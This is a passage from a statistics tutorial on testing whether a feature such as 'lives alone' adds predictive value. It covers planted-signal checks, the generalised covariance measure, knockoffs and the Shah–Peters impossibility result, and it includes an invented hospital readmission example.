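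All of this assumes that the trained models are close to the best possible ones. Linear models can't use either coin in the two-coin example, so the estimated gain would be close to zero. More test data would only narrow the interval around that wrong value. Conversely, *Getting Better from Worse* (2020) cautions against treating a gain in accuracy as proof that a feature matters, because adding columns of pure noise can make an ensemble of trees more accurate.

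*AICO* (2025) avoids retraining the model by masking the feature in the existing one. It compares the error on each test case with and without the mask and tests whether the median change is above zero. Its confidence intervals don't rely on large samples. But masking changes nothing if the model never learned to use the feature, and the median change is zero if the feature affects the error in fewer than half of the cases.

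### Planting weaker and weaker signals

An analyst can plant a signal in their own data to check whether the analysis would have found a relationship. This tests every step from training to the final score. Benchmarks also use planted signals to grade attribution methods.

Psychologists do something similar when an experiment finds no effect. *An attempt to replicate action-effect learning and its generalization without stimulus-stimulus learning* simulated 10,000 experiments for each of several known effect sizes. With 57 participants and an effect of 0.40 standard deviations, the analysis found evidence for the effect in 67% of the simulations and evidence against it in 0.2%. The other results were ambiguous. With 30 participants, it found evidence for the effect in only 38%.

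The hospital could check its readmission model as follows.

1. Add a column of artificial marks that are as common as living alone and unrelated to everything else.
2. Raise the readmission risk of marked patients by a chosen amount, by changing some of their outcomes from "not readmitted" to "readmitted". If 85% of them were not readmitted, changing one in 17 of those outcomes raises the risk by 5 percentage points.
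3. Retrain the model with the same settings and measure how much its predictions change when the mark is switched on and off.
4. Calculate the attribution score of the mark.
5. Repeat this many times with weaker and weaker signals. Include runs with no signal, which show how large both measurements can get by chance.

The results might look like this invented table, with 20 runs for each strength.

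| Planted rise in risk (percentage points) | Runs in which the model learned the signal | Runs in which the attribution score stood out |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 20 | 19 |
| 3 | 19 | 9 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 |

With a rise of 3 points, the model nearly always learns the signal, but the attribution method fails to reveal it in more than half of the runs. With a rise of 1 point, the model itself usually fails to learn the signal. So if living alone raised the risk of readmission by 5 points, its score would very probably have stood out. A low score is much weaker evidence against a rise of 3 points, and hardly any evidence against a rise of 1 point.

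This reasoning holds only for relationships that resemble the planted one. That one is the same rise for every marked patient, which is about the easiest pattern to learn. Living alone might matter only for patients over 80, or only for those who have just had surgery. The hospital can plant such patterns too, but not every possible one.

The marks are also unrelated to the other columns, whereas living alone is correlated with age and marital status. A model can get part of the information about living alone from those columns, which makes the real entry harder to detect than the mark. A more realistic mark would depend on the other columns as living alone does.

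### Comparing what the other features leave unexplained

Conditional independence tests examine the data without computing attribution scores. Their null hypothesis is that the feature adds no information about the target beyond what the other features provide. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proposes a test that can use any regression method.

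1. Predict the feature from all the other features, and subtract the prediction from the actual value to get a residual for each case.
2. Predict the outcome from the same other features, and calculate its residuals too.
3. Multiply the two residuals of each case to get a product Rᵢ.
4. Divide the average product by its standard error:

$$T=\frac{\sqrt{n}\;\bar R}{\mathrm{sd}(R)}$$

If the feature adds nothing, T approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so it falls outside ±1.96 about 5% of the time. If people who unexpectedly live alone are also readmitted unexpectedly often, the products tend to be positive and T is large.

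The main requirement for the two regressions is that the product of their mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n, so a good regression can partly make up for a poor one.

A relationship can exist even when T is small because, as Raskutti and colleagues note, an average product of zero excludes only a linear association between the residuals. In the two-coin example, each coin's residual is ½ or −½, and so is the outcome's. The product of either coin's residual and the outcome's is ¼ in half of the cases and −¼ in the other half, so it averages zero and the test detects no relationship.

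Shah and Peters offer a partial remedy. If a feature adds nothing to the others, no combination of it with them adds anything either, so the analyst can also test combinations. Coding both coins as 1 or −1 and multiplying the values gives a column that the test detects at once. However, the analyst has to choose the combinations without looking at the data, and will find only interactions that resemble the chosen ones.

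Testing the residuals for any kind of dependence can cause false alarms. Suppose that rush hour makes both bus and taxi journeys less predictable, and that the two are otherwise unrelated. Large residuals for buses and taxis then tend to occur at the same time of day, so the residuals are dependent even though a bus's delay adds no information about a taxi's once the time of day is known.

### Knockoffs

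Model-X knockoffs test many features together. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) describes how to generate an artificial copy of every feature, called a knockoff, without using the outcomes. Swapping any of the features with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of all the features and knockoffs unchanged.

The analyst then fits a model to the features and their knockoffs together. With the lasso, the statistic for feature j is the difference between the absolute size of its coefficient and that of its knockoff:

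$$W_j=|b_j|-|\tilde b_j|$$

If a feature adds nothing to the others, it is interchangeable with its knockoff, and W is as likely to be negative as positive, like the toss of a coin. The number of features with W at or below −t therefore gives a cautious estimate of how many irrelevant features have W at or above t. The analyst picks the smallest threshold t for which

$$\frac{1+\#\{j: W_j\le -t\}}{\#\{j: W_j\ge t\}}\;\le\; q$$

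and selects the features with W at or above t. This keeps the false discovery rate, the expected share of irrelevant features among those selected, at or below q. For example, if 22 features are above t and one is below −t, the ratio is 2/22, or 9%, which is low enough for q = 10%.

The guarantee covers only the selected features and doesn't limit how many relevant ones the procedure misses. With q = 10%, the procedure selects either no features or at least ten, because with nine the estimated false discovery rate would be at least 1/9, which is above 10%. If only five features matter, it will usually select none of them, however strong their effects are. A feature that can be predicted almost exactly from the others is also hard to select, because its knockoff has to be nearly identical to it, which leaves W close to zero.

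Candès and colleagues count a feature as irrelevant if it adds no information about the outcome beyond what the other features provide, so redundant features, such as identical blood pressure readings from both arms, can all go unselected.

Whether a feature is selected also depends on the method. In data on Crohn's disease from the United Kingdom, an analysis using knockoffs yielded twice as many discoveries as the original analysis, so at least half of the knockoff discoveries were missing from the original list.

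*Testing Conditional Independence in Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2019) replaces the columns of one feature or a group of features with knockoffs and tests whether the prediction error rises. This is a significance test of conditional importance, so a negative result can again simply mean that the model ignores those columns.

### Why no test covers every case

Shah and Peters prove that a test of conditional independence can't work without assumptions. If its false alarm rate is at most α for every continuous distribution in which the feature adds nothing to the others, then its probability of detecting a relationship is also at most α, whatever the relationship and however large the sample. At the usual level of 5%, such a test is no better at detecting relationships than ignoring the data and reporting one at random 5% of the time.

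The proof works by hiding the feature inside the other features. Suppose living alone affects readmission and a test detects this in 80% of samples. We then change the tenth decimal place of each patient's exact age in years to an even digit if the patient lives alone and an odd digit otherwise. In the altered data, age shows who lives alone, so the separate entry for living alone adds no information. But the ages have changed by less than a billionth of a year, so the test still detects a relationship in about 80% of samples, and all of these detections are false alarms. A test that avoids false alarms on the altered data must also miss the relationship in the original data.

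A test of marginal association can work whatever the distribution of the data. Shuffling the feature's column breaks any link with the outcome, so the analyst can see how the test statistic behaves when there is no link. For conditional association, the shuffling would also have to preserve the feature's link with the other features, and the analyst doesn't know exactly what that link is.

By the theorem, a test that met the 5% limit for every continuous distribution would come back negative at least 95% of the time, whether or not the feature mattered, so its negative results would be worthless. A useful test must exceed that limit for some distributions, and in practice it detects only certain kinds of relationship. Anyone who claims that a relationship is absent must therefore make assumptions about the form it could take.

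### Assumptions that make testing possible

In reality, the tenth decimal place of a person's age does not encode whether they live alone. If we assume that the chance of living alone changes smoothly with age, the altered data become impossible and the proof no longer applies. The generalised covariance measure relies on an assumption of this kind.

The assumption has to be stronger when there are more other features. With d of them, at least one of the two regression functions needs a smoothness of about d/2. This is a weak condition for one feature, but for 20 features it means roughly ten derivatives. The test can work with less smoothness if the relationships have a simpler structure, for example if each regression is a weighted sum of only a few features.

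Another reply is to use knowledge of how the features are distributed. In a randomised trial, a coin toss decides who gets the drug, so the analyst knows the distribution of treatment given everything measured beforehand. Candès and colleagues propose a conditional randomisation test for such cases. The analyst redraws the feature many times from its known distribution given the other features, recalculates the chosen statistic each time, and checks whether the real value is unusual compared with the recalculated ones. The test's false alarm rate is correct no matter how the outcome depends on the features.

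Knockoffs require the same kind of knowledge, which Candès and colleagues consider realistic for some genetic experiments and for studies with plenty of extra data on the features alone. It is less certain for hospital records, because nobody knows exactly how living alone depends on everything else in them. Even a correct distribution only protects against false alarms, so whether a negative result means anything still depends on which relationships the chosen statistic can detect.

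The theorem also doesn't apply if the other features take only a few values. The analyst can then test for an association within each group of patients who share the same values, and combine the results. Rounding ages into bands doesn't reliably achieve this, because age differences within a band can create a false association between living alone and readmission.

### A worked case

The hospital in the invented example has 40,000 patient records. The attribution score for living alone is close to zero, and the hospital would like to stop asking patients about it. Before looking at any further results, the hospital decides that the entry is worth keeping if it improves accuracy by at least 0.01 or is associated with a difference in readmission risk of at least 2 percentage points.

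The first comparison uses only this feature. Of the 12,000 patients who live alone, 15.6% were readmitted, compared with 15.0% of the others. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.2 to 1.4 percentage points, which is within the margin.

Retraining without the entry gives the result above, a gain of 0.002 with an interval from −0.004 to 0.008. This interval is within the margin of 0.01 for the two trained models. The wider interval for the best possible predictors extends to 0.018, so the hospital can't claim that the gain for them is also within the margin.

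The model learned a planted signal that raised risk uniformly by 3 points in 19 of 20 runs, so it would probably have learned a similar effect of living alone. When the hospital raised the risk by 6 points only for marked patients over 80, the model learned the signal in just 7 of 20 runs.

For the generalised covariance measure, the average product of the residuals is 0.0005 and their standard deviation is 0.15, so T is about 0.7. Dividing the average product by the feature's mean squared residual, 0.18, gives a difference in risk of 0.3 points, with an interval from −0.5 to 1.1. This difference is an average weighted towards patients whose living situation is hard to predict from the other columns. Because the planted signals had shown a weakness with older patients, the hospital repeats the calculation for the 2,000 patients over 80 and gets an interval from −2 to 6 points.

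The hospital can conclude that the entry adds less than 0.01 to the accuracy of this kind of model. If the two regressions are accurate enough, it can also conclude that living alone is associated with an average difference of less than 2 points in readmission risk, given the other columns. It can't rule out a larger difference among patients over 80, so it could reasonably drop the question for younger patients and keep asking the older ones.
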